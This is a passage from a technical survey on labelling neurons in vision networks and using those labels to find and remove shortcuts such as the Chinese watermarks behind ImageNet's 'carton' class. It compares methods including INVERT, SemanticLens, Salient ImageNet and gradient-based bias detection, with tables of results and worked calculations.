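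When INVERT could combine up to three concepts in a label, its average correlation rose from 0.024 to 0.051, slightly above that of LINE's single labels. Some of the shortfall with single labels therefore seems to come from giving one name to neurons that respond to several things.

### How often other images activate the neuron

CoSy tests whether images of the labelled concept activate the neuron. How often other images activate it matters just as much to someone who wants to use the neuron to detect that concept. Dalal and colleagues call this the label's error margin. They measured it for the neurons they had labelled by concept induction, first on the Google images and then on 1,050 of the ADE20K photographs with extra annotations.

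The table shows the percentage of images without the concept that activated the neuron above each of four thresholds. Each threshold is a share of the neuron's maximum activation. The first number in each cell is for Google images and the second is for ADE20K. The figures for "building" count images that activated two neurons together.

| Label | Above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
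| Building | 43.4 / 11.5 | 12.3 / 5.2 | 2.3 / 1.5 | 0.2 / 0.0 |
| Crosswalk | 28.2 / 21.5 | 6.8 / 16.4 | 1.5 / 9.8 | 0.5 / 2.9 |
| Buffet | 32.7 / 40.1 | 12.4 / 25.8 | 3.7 / 9.5 | 0.8 / 1.8 |

Dalal and colleagues expected the Google figures to be upper limits for new images. This holds for "building" but not for "buffet", and for "crosswalk" only at the lowest threshold. They tested 33 labels at four thresholds and found a significant difference in 72 of 132 cases. In a further test, error margins were lower on ADE20K, but this test included only the cases that had already passed, so it provides little evidence about the rest. Error margins measured on one set of images can be much too low for another.

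These margins are also easy to misread. A margin of 12.4% for "buffet" means that 12.4% of images without a buffet activate the neuron. Dalal and colleagues instead interpret it to mean that the neuron is wrong in at most about 12.4% of the cases in which it detects a buffet. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a buffet and all 100 activate the neuron. If 12.4% of the other 9,900 also activate it, that adds about 1,230 images, so only 100 of about 1,330 detections, or 7.5%, would be right.

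The result of checking a label depends on how common the concept is, so a report should state both the error margin and the share of images that show the concept. For the concept "buffet", a higher threshold reduces false detections but also misses some real buffets.

### What a formal guarantee covers

Even with a good metric, a label may owe its score to the particular images in the probing dataset. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, from December 2025, calculates how large this effect can be. It treats the probing images as a random sample from a larger population and compares a concept's score on the sample with its score on the whole population. For a list of |C| concepts, with probability at least 1 − δ,

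|score on the sample − score on the population| ≤ r

for every concept at once. The concept that wins on the sample therefore scores at most 2r below the best concept on the population.

The size of r depends on the metric. For INVERT's AUC, with n images and a concept that appears in a share ρ of them,

r = √[ log(2|C|/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) ]

INVERT uses 50,000 ImageNet images and 1,473 concepts. For a class that covers 0.1% of the images, with δ = 0.05, r is 0.33, so the guarantee allows the winning class's AUC to be as much as 0.66 below the best class's. AUC ranges only from 0 to 1, so this guarantee is too weak to reassure. Reducing r to 0.05 would take about 2.2 million images. For a concept that appears in 10% of the images, r is 0.035 with the original 50,000, and the guarantee is useful.

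Such bounds cover the worst case, and typical errors are smaller. In the paper's simulations, errors shrank roughly with the square root of the number of images, so halving the error took about four times as many images. For a concept present in one image in 1,000, the errors in AUC were much larger than those in IoU, which is another reason not to rely on AUC alone for rare concepts.

The guarantee's two main assumptions are that the list of concepts is finite and that the images are independent random draws from the population of interest. Most methods use a finite list, but the assumption about images fails if someone uses holiday photographs to label a network that will process security footage. The guarantee also doesn't make up for a poor metric. If the correct label is "dog" but "spaniel" has a higher AUC on the whole population, using more images makes the method more likely to choose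 "spaniel".

### Does the label survive a new sample?

The same paper proposes a practical test of stability, Bootstrap Explanation. It draws a new dataset of the same size from the probing images, with replacement, so some images appear several times and others not at all. It labels the neuron again, repeats this 100 times, and counts how often the neuron gets each label. It then adds labels to a set, most frequent first, until they account for, say, 95 of the 100 runs. The user gets this set instead of a single label.

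The table shows how stable the labels were for two methods and three networks. It gives the average share of runs that produced the most common label, and the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of the runs.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect: top label | CLIP-Dissect: labels needed | Network Dissection: top label | Network Dissection: labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 3.1 | 79.2% | 2.1 |
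| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 5.9 | 91.3% | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 5.6 | 27.8% | 7.0 |

For the transformer ViT-B/16, CLIP-Dissect gave a neuron its most common label in only about half the runs. A single run doesn't show this variation. Some of it may be harmless, because near-synonyms count as different labels. Stable labels can also be wrong, as most would be if a method labelled every neuron "black".

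The paper also guarantees, with a stated probability, that the set contains the right concept. If the right concept were missing from a set that covers 95 of 100 runs, at least 95 runs would have chosen something else, which is very unlikely if each run is usually right. The guarantee requires the right concept to be on the list and to beat every other concept by a fixed margin on the population. Nobody can confirm either condition for a hidden neuron. The proof also treats the runs as independent, although they all reuse the same images. The set is therefore best used as a measure of uncertainty, without relying on the stated probability.

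It takes little computation because the networks process the images only once. With CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs added about 30% to the computing time for about 1,200 concepts and more than doubled it for 20,000 words.

### Changing the probing dataset

Resampling can't reveal a problem that affects all the probing images. If none of them contains a watermark, a neuron that detects watermarks will get a wrong label in every resample. INVERT first labelled one such neuron "African chameleon".

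The label can also depend on the size of the dataset. In an example from *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations*, CLIP-Dissect labelled one ResNet-50 neuron "merchandising" with 100 ImageNet images, "slogan" with 1,000, and the more concrete "signage" with both 10,000 and 50,000. A simple check is to relabel the neuron with a fifth of the images and see whether the label changes.

Switching to a different kind of image can change much more, as it did when CLIP-Dissect used the tiny photographs of CIFAR-100. Oikarinen and colleagues point to a similar effect in the language model BERT, where neurons that looked interpretable on one dataset seemed to do something completely different on another. They suspect this was partly due to looking only at the inputs that activated the neurons most. A neuron can respond to the same broad range of things in two datasets and still have quite different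 top examples in each.

Important neurons are therefore worth labelling with at least two image collections from different sources, including one that resembles the images the network will be used on. If the labels differ, testing both on the combined images with correlation or IoU can show whether one fits better or whether describing the neuron requires both.

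## Testing for a suspected shortcut

People who audit a vision model often suspect a particular shortcut, such as hospital markings on X-rays or watermarks on photographs. Neuron labels can help test the suspicion, but only if the concept set includes the suspected feature. The test has five steps.

1. Collect images that show the feature, or add it to ordinary images with a program. Keep a copy of each image without it.
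2. Add the feature to the concept set, and record for every probing image whether it is present.
3. Label the neurons again and note which labels now name the feature.
4. Follow the weights from these neurons to the classes they support.
5. Add the feature to images, or remove it, and measure how the predictions change.

Researchers have tried all five steps on the Chinese watermarks in ImageNet.

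### How the watermarks came to light

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), Anders, Weber and colleagues looked for shortcuts using heatmaps that mark which parts of an image supported a prediction. They used a program to group similar heatmaps, so nobody had to inspect every image. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), this technique revealed that a VGG16 network used Chinese watermarks to recognise the class "carton".

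Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found these watermarks across the middle of many carton photographs in the training set. They name a carton factory or a contact person there. Many carton photographs also have a timestamp or web address in the bottom-right corner, but *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* calls this an unlikely shortcut, because the usual cropping removes that corner before the image reaches the network. Such cropping is worth checking for before making test images.

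Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, came across the watermarks while looking for neurons that behave unlike the rest of their layer. One was neuron 154 in the last hidden layer of a ResNet18. Images synthesised to activate it as strongly as possible showed patterns like Chinese characters. To check, the researchers pasted random Chinese characters onto ordinary photographs. The neuron separated the altered photographs from the originals with an AUC of 0.94, the highest of the 512 neurons in the layer. Given the synthetic images for this neuron and similar ones, the network mostly predicted "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" and "broom".

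Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, then tested the output neurons of 20 ImageNet models. They pasted seven random characters onto each of 998 photographs, in four versions: Chinese, Latin, Hindi and numerals. For Latin, Hindi and numerals, the most sensitive classes were ones that naturally involve text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". For Chinese, they included "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which don't naturally involve text. Responding to text is a shortcut for classes like "broom", though not for "book jacket", so comparing the scripts matters as much as the scores.

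In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to the Chinese characters. AUC measures whether a class's score tends to shift when the text appears. A score can shift consistently without becoming the highest, so this result doesn't show that watermarks can change the prediction to any of the 285 classes.

### Adding the concept

Bykov and colleagues made 100 images by overlaying random text on random ImageNet photographs, 50 with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text. They added these images, along with the two new concepts, to the ImageNet validation set. Before the addition, when the set had no watermark concept, INVERT had labelled one neuron "African chameleon". Afterwards, it labelled the same neuron "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

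The Latin images are a useful control, because a neuron that responds to any overlaid text should score about as well on both concepts. But this search allowed only one concept per label, so it could not have returned "Chinese text OR Latin text". Someone repeating the experiment should report the AUC for both concepts.

Searching neurons with an image-text model is a quicker first check. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a tool that uses Mobile-CLIP to represent each neuron as a vector, so users can search for neurons by typing a word. In a ResNet50v2, the query "watermark" found neurons for watermarks and other overlaid text. The search needs no new images, but its results depend on Mobile-CLIP, so pasting text onto images is still a good way to confirm them.

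### Merging image collections

Adding images means merging two datasets. If D₁ has concepts C₁ and D₂ has concepts C₂, the merged dataset D₁ ∪ D₂ has concepts C₁ ∪ C₂. Bykov and colleagues require every image in the merged dataset to be labelled yes or no for every concept. An image without a label for a concept can't count towards the AUC for that concept, and treating the missing label as "no" may be wrong.

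Suppose one hospital supplies 100 X-rays and marks the 10 that show a metal token. A second hospital supplies another 100, of which 50 show tokens that nobody marked. If the user counts all of the second hospital's X-rays as negatives, a neuron that responds perfectly to tokens will activate equally on the 10 marked images and on 50 of the 190 negatives. Its AUC under INVERT's formula is then 140/190, or 0.74.

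In the watermark test, the new images should keep their old labels, since a dog with Chinese text across it is still a dog. The original images also need correct labels for Chinese text, because some ImageNet photographs already contain it. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov and colleagues had to discard two of their 1,000 photographs for this reason. At the same rate, about 100 of the 50,000 validation images would wrongly count as "no" for Chinese text, twice as many as the 50 that count as "yes". This would lower a perfect neuron's AUC by only about 0.002, but its IoU, calculated over whole images, would fall from 1 to 0.33.

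The two collections may also differ in ways unrelated to the concept. If all the marked tokens come from one hospital, a neuron that responds to that hospital's scanner will also get a high AUC for "metal token". Pasting text onto ImageNet photographs avoids this problem, because the new images come from the same source as the old ones.

### The "carton" circuit

A ResNet18 calculates the score of each class directly from its last hidden layer:

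class score = bias + Σ (weight × activation)

The sum runs over the layer's 512 neurons, so a neuron with a large positive weight raises the class's score whenever it is active. Bykov and colleagues labelled the whole layer with INVERT and looked at the three neurons with the largest weights to "carton". One was neuron 296, a "box" detector. Another was neuron 154, which had stood out in *DORA* and whose label now included "Chinese text". They call these neurons and their connections to the class a circuit.

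They also made a separate heatmap for each neuron on a single image, a carton with a watermark. The heatmap for neuron 296 highlighted the box, and the heatmap for neuron 154 highlighted only the watermark. A single heatmap for "carton" would have mixed the two.

The heatmaps show where each neuron's evidence lies in the image, but not how much the prediction depends on it. Suppose the "box" neuron has a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 3, and the "Chinese text" neuron has a weight of 0.4 and an activation of 2. They then add 1.5 and 0.8 to the score. If the watermark disappears and the "Chinese text" activation drops to 0.1, that neuron's contribution falls to 0.04 and the score falls by 0.76. The prediction changes only if another class was less than 0.76 behind.

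For this circuit, Bykov and colleagues searched for formulas of three concepts and set α, the smallest share of images a label may cover, to 0.002. With 50,100 images, a label had to cover at least 101, but "Chinese text" covered only 50, so the neuron's full label must join it to something else with OR. To get a label that names only the added concept, the user has to add more images of it or lower α.

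Neurons in earlier layers have no direct weights to the classes, so the user needs a method that traces their influence through the layers in between. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* traced the influence of a watermark neuron in the ResNet50v2 and found it highly relevant to the classes "Lakeland Terrier", "bulletproof vest" and "safe". "Safe" was also among the sensitive classes in *Mark My Words*, so it is a good candidate for the next step.

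### Changing the watermark

Li and colleagues made ImageNet-W, a version of the ImageNet validation set in which every photograph has the same transparent Chinese watermark. None of the original carton photographs has such a watermark, and a ResNet-50 classified 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% over all classes. The table shows how adding the watermark changed the accuracy of several models, in percentage points.

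| Model | Accuracy without watermark | Change, all classes | Change, cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| ResNet-50, trained on stylised images | 60.1% | −17.3 | +52 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/32) | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 |
| MAE (ViT-H/14) | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| Average of all models tested | 78.6% | −10.7 | +26.7 |

The validation set has only 50 carton photographs, and the ResNet-50 went from 24 correct to 44. This is strong evidence that the class depends on watermarks, because covering part of a picture should normally make the object harder to recognise. CLIP gained 12 points, although it was never trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION, a much larger collection of web images used to train some versions of CLIP.

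The drop over all classes is harder to interpret. The ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points of accuracy, but its average predicted probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so many of the new errors were probably predictions of other classes. Some of the drop may be unrelated to Chinese text, because any overlay hides part of the picture.

Li and colleagues also tried other texts on the ResNet-50. The English word "shortcut" lowered overall accuracy by 6.4 points and six Chinese numerals lowered it by 6.1, but the numerals raised accuracy on cartons by 22 points and the English word by only 8. The gain on cartons is therefore a more specific sign of this shortcut than the overall drop. The numerals had a much weaker effect than the more intricate characters in ImageNet-W, so a test with the wrong text could underestimate the shortcut.

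Another option is to show the model images that contain the suspected features but not the object. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* did this for the class "ox", which seemed to depend partly on palm trees, carts and Indian people. The "ox" score separated real ox photographs almost perfectly from generated images showing only one of these features, with an AUC above 0.98. When the generated images combined all three, the AUC fell to 0.91 and "ox" was among the top five predictions for over half of them. Testing the features only one at a time would have missed most of this effect.

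Researchers still use watermarks to test models. *SwordBench* (2026) gives each of ten ImageNet classes its own watermark during training, then measures the gap in accuracy between clean and watermarked images. Because researchers plant the shortcut themselves, they know the right answer in advance.

### Does the class depend on the neuron?

A label such as "Chinese text" shows only that a neuron responds to the feature. In *DORA*, Bykov and colleagues retrained a DenseNet121 on chest X-rays, and a neuron that had detected Latin text still did so almost as well, with an AUC of 0.81, down from 0.84. The neuron could be a risk, since X-rays often carry letters, but the AUC doesn't show whether any diagnosis depends on it.

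Weights add some evidence. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) grouped neurons by the size of their weights and removed one group at a time from a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50. Removing the top 10% reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, and retraining did not restore it. The networks recovered from the loss of any other group. Large weights therefore matter to a network as a whole, but a neuron with a large weight to "carton" contributes nothing to the classification of an image on which it is inactive.

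Multiplying the weight by the activation gives the neuron's contribution to one image's score. Removing the neuron might still leave the prediction unchanged, because other neurons may carry the same information. The strongest evidence comes from an intervention, which means changing either the image or the neuron and measuring the result.

Interventions sometimes contradict what a neuron's responses suggest. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) identified 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy kind of image noise. Restoring only these neurons did not improve the network's reconstruction of the image. The paper also cites an earlier finding that a neuron's selectivity for a class is a poor guide to the effect of removing that neuron.

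A class may still rely on a shortcut even if switching off one neuron changes its score little. In an aircraft classifier, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) switched off eight features one at a time. The score of the correct class fell by only 0.098 on average, though switching off random features had almost no effect. Altering the image had a much larger effect, probably because the evidence was spread over many features. The evidence from the watermarks is also spread over several neurons, since those most similar to neuron 154 also respond to Chinese text. Switching off neuron 154 alone could therefore leave much of the shortcut in place.

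Changing the image affects all these neurons at once, so it is the better test of whether a class depends on the feature. But pasted text may not resemble real watermarks. The images in *Mark My Words* have random characters in random positions, while the real watermarks name carton factories and run across the middle of the image. Li and colleagues found that the wording need not match, but their results with numerals show that the characters' shapes matter.

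Removing real watermarks from training photographs of cartons would also be useful. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly use generative models for such edits and other models to filter the results. Someone should still check a sample for unintended changes, as with the photographs edited to test LINE's labels.

### Switching the neurons off

If a class depends on a shortcut, switching off the labelled neurons might reduce that dependence. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, the paper that introduced MILAN, tested this with a planted shortcut. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on ten ImageNet classes, with 1,000 images each. Half the training images had the correct class name written in the top-left corner. In the test set, every image had a random class name, which was usually wrong.

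The network classified 69.9% of test images correctly without misleading text and 58.8% with it. MILAN used "text", "word" or "letter" to describe 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. Hernandez and colleagues switched off each of the 300 on its own and measured how much accuracy fell on held-out training images. They then switched the neurons off one after another, starting with those that had reduced accuracy least.

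| Neurons switched off | Accuracy with misleading text |
|---|---|
| None | 58.8% |
| 8 text neurons | 61.9% |
| 13 text neurons | 63.7% |

Switching off 13 neurons recovered 4.9 of the 11.1 points of accuracy lost to the misleading text. When the same procedure could choose from all neurons instead of only those labelled as text, accuracy rose by less than one point, so the labels helped. But Hernandez and colleagues chose 13 by trying different numbers on the misleading test set, which a user would not normally have. Using only the held-out training images, they would have stopped at 8 neurons and gained 3.1 points.

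The held-out images are a poor test here because half of them also have the correct class name in the corner. A neuron that responds to this text looks useful on them, so the procedure tends to keep the neurons that the shortcut relies on most. A better validation set would include images with the wrong class name or no name.

Bykov and colleagues tried a different remedy in *Mark My Words*. They ranked the 2,204 outputs of a DenseNet-161's last hidden layer by how well they detected Chinese text, left out the most sensitive ones and trained a new final layer on the Caltech-256 photographs. Leaving out 0.5% of the outputs, or about 11, made the new classes much less sensitive to the text, and leaving out as many as 10% had no significant effect on accuracy. Retraining probably helps, because the new layer can learn to rely on the remaining outputs. However, they measured sensitivity by AUC,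 not by how often a watermark changed a prediction.

Anders and colleagues proposed two other corrections. One suppresses the shortcut's signal inside the network and needs little or no training. The other adds the shortcut to training images of every class, so that it no longer helps distinguish the classes, and then continues training. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several corrections on small datasets with very strong shortcuts. A method that retrains the network on edited images was the most consistent. Most of the others require labels showing which images contain the shortcut, and the yes-or-no answers from the second step of the test can serve as these labels.

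They also found that settings are hard to choose reliably when few validation images break the link between the shortcut and the class. The held-out images in the MILAN experiment had the same weakness, since none showed a wrong class name.

Correcting one shortcut can also strengthen another. Training on stylised images is meant to make a network rely less on texture. But in Li and colleagues' results, adding the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 52 points for a ResNet-50 trained this way, compared with 40 for an ordinary one. After switching off watermark neurons, it is therefore worth remeasuring the model's reliance on backgrounds and textures as well as on watermarks.

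## Searching for shortcuts nobody suspected

INVERT named the watermark neuron "Chinese text" only because researchers already knew about the watermarks and had added that concept to its list. A neuron that detects an unlisted shortcut gets the name of some other concept, and a longer list helps only if it includes the right words.

### Comparing neurons with what a class should depend on

SemanticLens, which Maximilian Dreyer and colleagues present in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, still uses lists of concepts, but it also flags neurons that match nothing on them. For each class, the user lists valid and spurious concepts. For "ox", the valid concepts include "curved horns" and "wide muzzle", and the spurious ones include "palm tree".

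1. Find the images that activate each neuron most (30 are enough on ImageNet) and crop them to the part that matters to the neuron.
2. Encode the crops with an image-text model and average the results, so that one vector represents the neuron.
3. Encode the listed concepts and an empty text, which serves as a baseline.
4. Compute how well the neuron aligns with each list.
5. Measure how much the neuron contributes to the class on test images, because a spurious neuron that the class doesn't use is harmless to it.

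The alignment score for the spurious list is

spurious alignment = max over listed concepts c of [s(c, neuron) − s(empty text, neuron)]

where s is the cosine similarity between two vectors. The valid alignment is the same calculation for the other list. Suppose a neuron's similarity is 0.26 to "palm tree", 0.19 to "curved horns" and 0.21 to the empty text, and no other concept comes closer. Its spurious alignment is 0.05 and its valid alignment is −0.02, so the audit flags it. If neither score is above zero, the neuron matches nothing on the lists and someone should look at its images.

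These unmatched neurons can reveal unsuspected shortcuts. Dreyer and colleagues inspected the ones that mattered for "ox" in a ResNet50v2 and found neurons for Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. The neuron for Indian people also mattered for "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw", so finding one such neuron can reveal several classes worth checking.

Naming neurons by eye is not fully reliable either. The paper identifies neuron 179 in one layer as the one for Indian people, but elsewhere describes the same neuron as responding to long-furred animals on grass. One of the numbers may be a misprint, or the neuron may respond to both.

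A bigger weakness is that a neuron stays unmatched only if it is unlike everything on both lists. A neuron for tractors would probably be closer to "cart" than to an empty text, so it would get the wrong name and nobody would inspect it. Lengthening the lists leaves fewer neurons to inspect but makes this mistake more likely.

Dreyer and colleagues audited 26 more ImageNet classes and found that the network relied partly on spurious or background features for every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". One relevant background neuron was enough for a class to count, so the result doesn't show that the network would fail to recognise a shovel without snow.

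They also audited a skin cancer classifier, a VGG-16, by comparing its neurons with the signs that dermatologists look for. They found neurons for red skin, sticking plasters and rulers. Red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma". Removing 40 of the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer made the network only slightly less sensitive to these features. When they gave the images a reddish tint, accuracy on harmless lesions still fell by over 20%. Only retraining on images with artificially added artefacts reduced the sensitivity much.

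That fall is odd, because if red skin counts towards "not melanoma", a red tint should have made harmless lesions easier to classify. Perhaps the network doesn't respond to the tint as it does to red skin, or perhaps the label "red skin" leaves out part of how the network uses colour.

### Asking people about every feature

*Salient ImageNet* (2021) has people judge each feature from pictures instead of using lists. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, the researchers took the five neurons that mattered most to a network's prediction of the class. They showed a visualisation of each neuron to five online workers, beside a description of the class and three photographs of the object. The workers chose whether the highlighted feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. A feature counted as core if most of the five chose the main object, and as spurious otherwise.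 Of the 1,160 features, 160 were judged spurious.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended this to all 1,000 classes, or about 25,000 judgements at five per feature. Of 5,000 class-feature pairs, 630 were spurious, spread over 357 classes. For 15 classes, all five features were spurious. Because the visualisations used only the top five images, the researchers also checked whether each feature highlighted the same thing in many more images. It did for 96% of core features and 87% of spurious ones.

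This is the largest search described here, but the workers judge only whether a feature is part of the object. If a network recognises cows by their brown colour, the workers will label the colour as core because it is part of the cow. The procedure also misses any shortcut that ranks below the top five features for its class.

The workers didn't have to name the features. In 2026 Zaigrajew and colleagues tried naming such features with LINE, their method, which uses a language model to propose labels and generated pictures to test them. They compared LINE's pictures for spurious features, such as the top five for "bathing cap", with those from DEXTER and DiffExplainer, two methods that optimise a prompt to activate the feature as strongly as possible. On average, LINE's pictures activated the features more strongly than DEXTER's. They often activated them less strongly than DiffExplainer's,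 but DiffExplainer's pictures contained more visual noise.

In one failure, LINE described a feature as "graduation attire", although pictures of graduation attire activated it only weakly. Zaigrajew and colleagues think that the feature was hard to describe and that LINE started from unrelated ImageNet class names. The phrase may have come from ImageNet's classes for academic gowns and mortarboards. The test began with features that people had already judged spurious, so it measured how well LINE describes shortcuts, not whether it can find them.

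All these procedures rely on the images that activate a neuron most, which may not reveal a shortcut. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a small network to recognise white shapes. In about 60% of the training images, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The six images with the highest score for "square" showed large squares, with no sign that position mattered. Among six images with a score near zero, three showed other shapes on the left, which suggests that being on the left had raised their scores. This was an output neuron in a toy network, so hidden neurons may behave differently, but checking some mid-range images alongside the top ones takes little effort.

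### Features that matter but rarely appear

Another way to find shortcuts is to search for features that strongly influence a class but rarely occur with it, as Chen, Li and Peng (2026) do for vision transformers in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*.

Chen and colleagues study features instead of individual neurons. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the block of neurons in each transformer layer. Like a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder does this with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Its weights also show how strongly one feature feeds into a later one, so nobody has to run images through the network to find out. People still have to name the features by looking at the images that activate them most.

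Chen and colleagues search for shortcuts by first finding the feature that most influences a class's score. They then count how often each earlier feature that feeds into it is active at the same time as that feature, using images of the class from three datasets.

| | Often active together | Rarely active together |
|---|---|---|
| Large weight | treated as a genuine feature of the class | flagged as spurious |
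| Small weight | common but not used to recognise the class | ignored |

In a transformer trained on ImageNet, the search flagged "graffiti" as a possible shortcut for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds. Both agree with earlier findings, which is encouraging. But the paper shows only these two classes and doesn't report how many of the flagged features were really shortcuts.

The rule can fail. It will count "grass" as a genuine feature of cows if nearly every photograph of a cow includes grass, and it may count "tongue" as a spurious feature of hummingbirds if only a few photographs show the tongue.

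There is also a technical problem. Chen and colleagues warn that two features can have a large weight between them without really interacting, because many features share the same connections. To correct for this, they multiply each weight by how often the two features are active together:

corrected weight = share of images on which both are active × raw weight

The search for shortcuts targets large weights between features that are rarely active together, and these weights are the most likely to be false connections. A flagged feature therefore needs a separate test, such as painting graffiti onto images of other vehicles.

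The researchers also tested the corrected weights more generally. For 50 random ImageNet classes, they replaced ten features with their average values and measured the accuracy.

| Network | Unchanged | Ten random features | Ten largest raw weights | Ten largest corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 48% | 22% |
| DINO | 76% | 73% | 67% | 62% |
| Transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 70% | 66% | 60% | 44% |

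So the corrected weights do find features that the networks need. This isn't evidence about shortcuts, because removing valid features would lower accuracy too.

A further test used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training images the background nearly always matches the bird, so a classifier can learn to rely on the background. Chen and colleagues compared the features that CLIP used on water backgrounds with those it used on land, and removed the ones that appeared in only one of the two sets. Accuracy on water birds shown on land rose from 48% to 71%, compared with 60% for the best rival method. Accuracy on land birds shown on land fell from 98% to 95%.

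This is a good result for removing a known shortcut, but the researchers had to know that the background was the problem to sort the images. They also don't report accuracy for land birds on water, which would have fallen if the change had simply made the classifier predict "water bird" more often.

### Working back from mistakes

The method in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) needs the correct class of each image but no information about the shortcut. They reason that when a classifier mistakes a water bird on land for a land bird, the bird is still in the picture, so the missing feature is more likely to be the water.

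1. Cut patches from the images that the network assigns to a class, and break their activations down into ten concepts. Each concept is a combination of neurons.
2. Collect the network's mistakes: images of the class that it missed, and other images that it wrongly assigned to the class.
3. For each mistake, use the gradient to nudge the activations in the direction that would correct it.
4. Record which concepts this switches on or off.
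5. Give each concept a bias score, and flag those above 0.55.

The score is

bias score = ½ × (net share of missed images on which the concept switches on + net share of wrongly included images on which it switches off)

Suppose the network misses 100 water birds. A concept for water is active on 10 of them before the nudge and on 80 after it, a net share of 0.7. The network also mistakes 50 land birds for water birds, and the concept is active on 45 of these before the nudge and on 20 after it, a net share of 0.5. The bias score is 0.6, so the method flags the concept.

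Vitry and colleagues then suppressed the flagged concepts without retraining the network. They tested this on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task was to recognise blond hair and the known shortcut was gender. The worst group is the combination of class and shortcut with the lowest accuracy, such as water birds on land.

| | Unchanged | Flagged concepts suppressed | Random concepts suppressed |
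|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| Waterbirds, all images | 82.1% | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| CelebA, worst group | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| CelebA, all images | 95.3% | 94.9% | 94.1% |

The gain on Waterbirds is large, and random suppression doesn't reproduce it, but the researchers used their knowledge of the backgrounds to choose the settings for this dataset. CelebA is the fairer test because they reused the same settings there, but its result is less certain. Random suppression varied so much between runs (45.4% ± 17.9) that it could easily have matched the method's 53.8%.

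To name the flagged concepts, Vitry and colleagues ran an open-vocabulary image classifier on each concept's top patches. On Waterbirds, the names included "bamboo" for land birds and "sea" for water birds, which clearly describe the background. On CelebA, the names for a flagged "blond" concept were "human hair", "hair" and "body hair". Judging by the patches, the concept seems to represent the shape and length of hair, not its colour, and length is a clue to gender. The statistics flagged this problem, but anyone reading only the label "hair" would have accepted the concept as a valid reason to predict "blond".

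The method needs the model to make enough mistakes, so it is least useful for an accurate model tested on images that contain the shortcut it learned. It may also raise false alarms. In networks trained on coloured digits without a shortcut, no concept scored above 0.7, but the threshold for flagging a concept is 0.55.

### Who decides, and how often they are right

All these searches need a definition of a shortcut. SemanticLens takes it from the user's lists, and Salient ImageNet takes it from the majority judgment of five workers. Chen and colleagues define a shortcut by how often a feature occurs with the class, and Vitry and colleagues define it by what would correct the network's mistakes. The last two definitions can flag something nobody thought of, but a person still has to decide whether the feature is acceptable. For example, water might be a good clue if the camera will only photograph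 one lake.

None of the studies reports what share of its flagged features proved harmful when tested individually. Salient ImageNet's check confirmed that 547 of the 630 spurious features highlight the same thing across many images, but it did not show that they cause errors. Vitry and colleagues suppressed all the flagged concepts at once, about four per network on Waterbirds, so one of them could account for most of the gain. In Dreyer and colleagues' tests for "ox", the flagged features had little effect unless they were combined. A long list of flagged features is therefore best treated as a set of candidates for testing.

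### Whether the labels find more

A direct comparison would run neuron labelling and other searches on the same networks. The April 2026 study by Delzer and Bender comes closest, but it includes no method that labels neurons. For finding shortcuts, it covers only SpRAy, which groups images by their heatmaps. It also compares five corrections:

- DFR retrains the last layer on a balanced set of images.
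- Group DRO gives more weight in training to the groups with the most errors.
- P-ClArC removes the direction in the activations that represents the shortcut.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network to be less sensitive to that direction.
- CFKD edits images until the prediction changes, and asks a teacher whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.

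The conditions were hard because eight of the nine datasets had only 1,000 images each, with as few as ten in the smallest group. SpRAy worked almost perfectly when the shortcut was the brightness of the background, and gave usable groups for five of the nine datasets. When the shortcut was a watermark's opacity, only 20% of the images in one of SpRAy's small groups belonged there. SpRAy failed completely when the shortcut was gender. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers had to pick out the groups by eye. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have picked them out.

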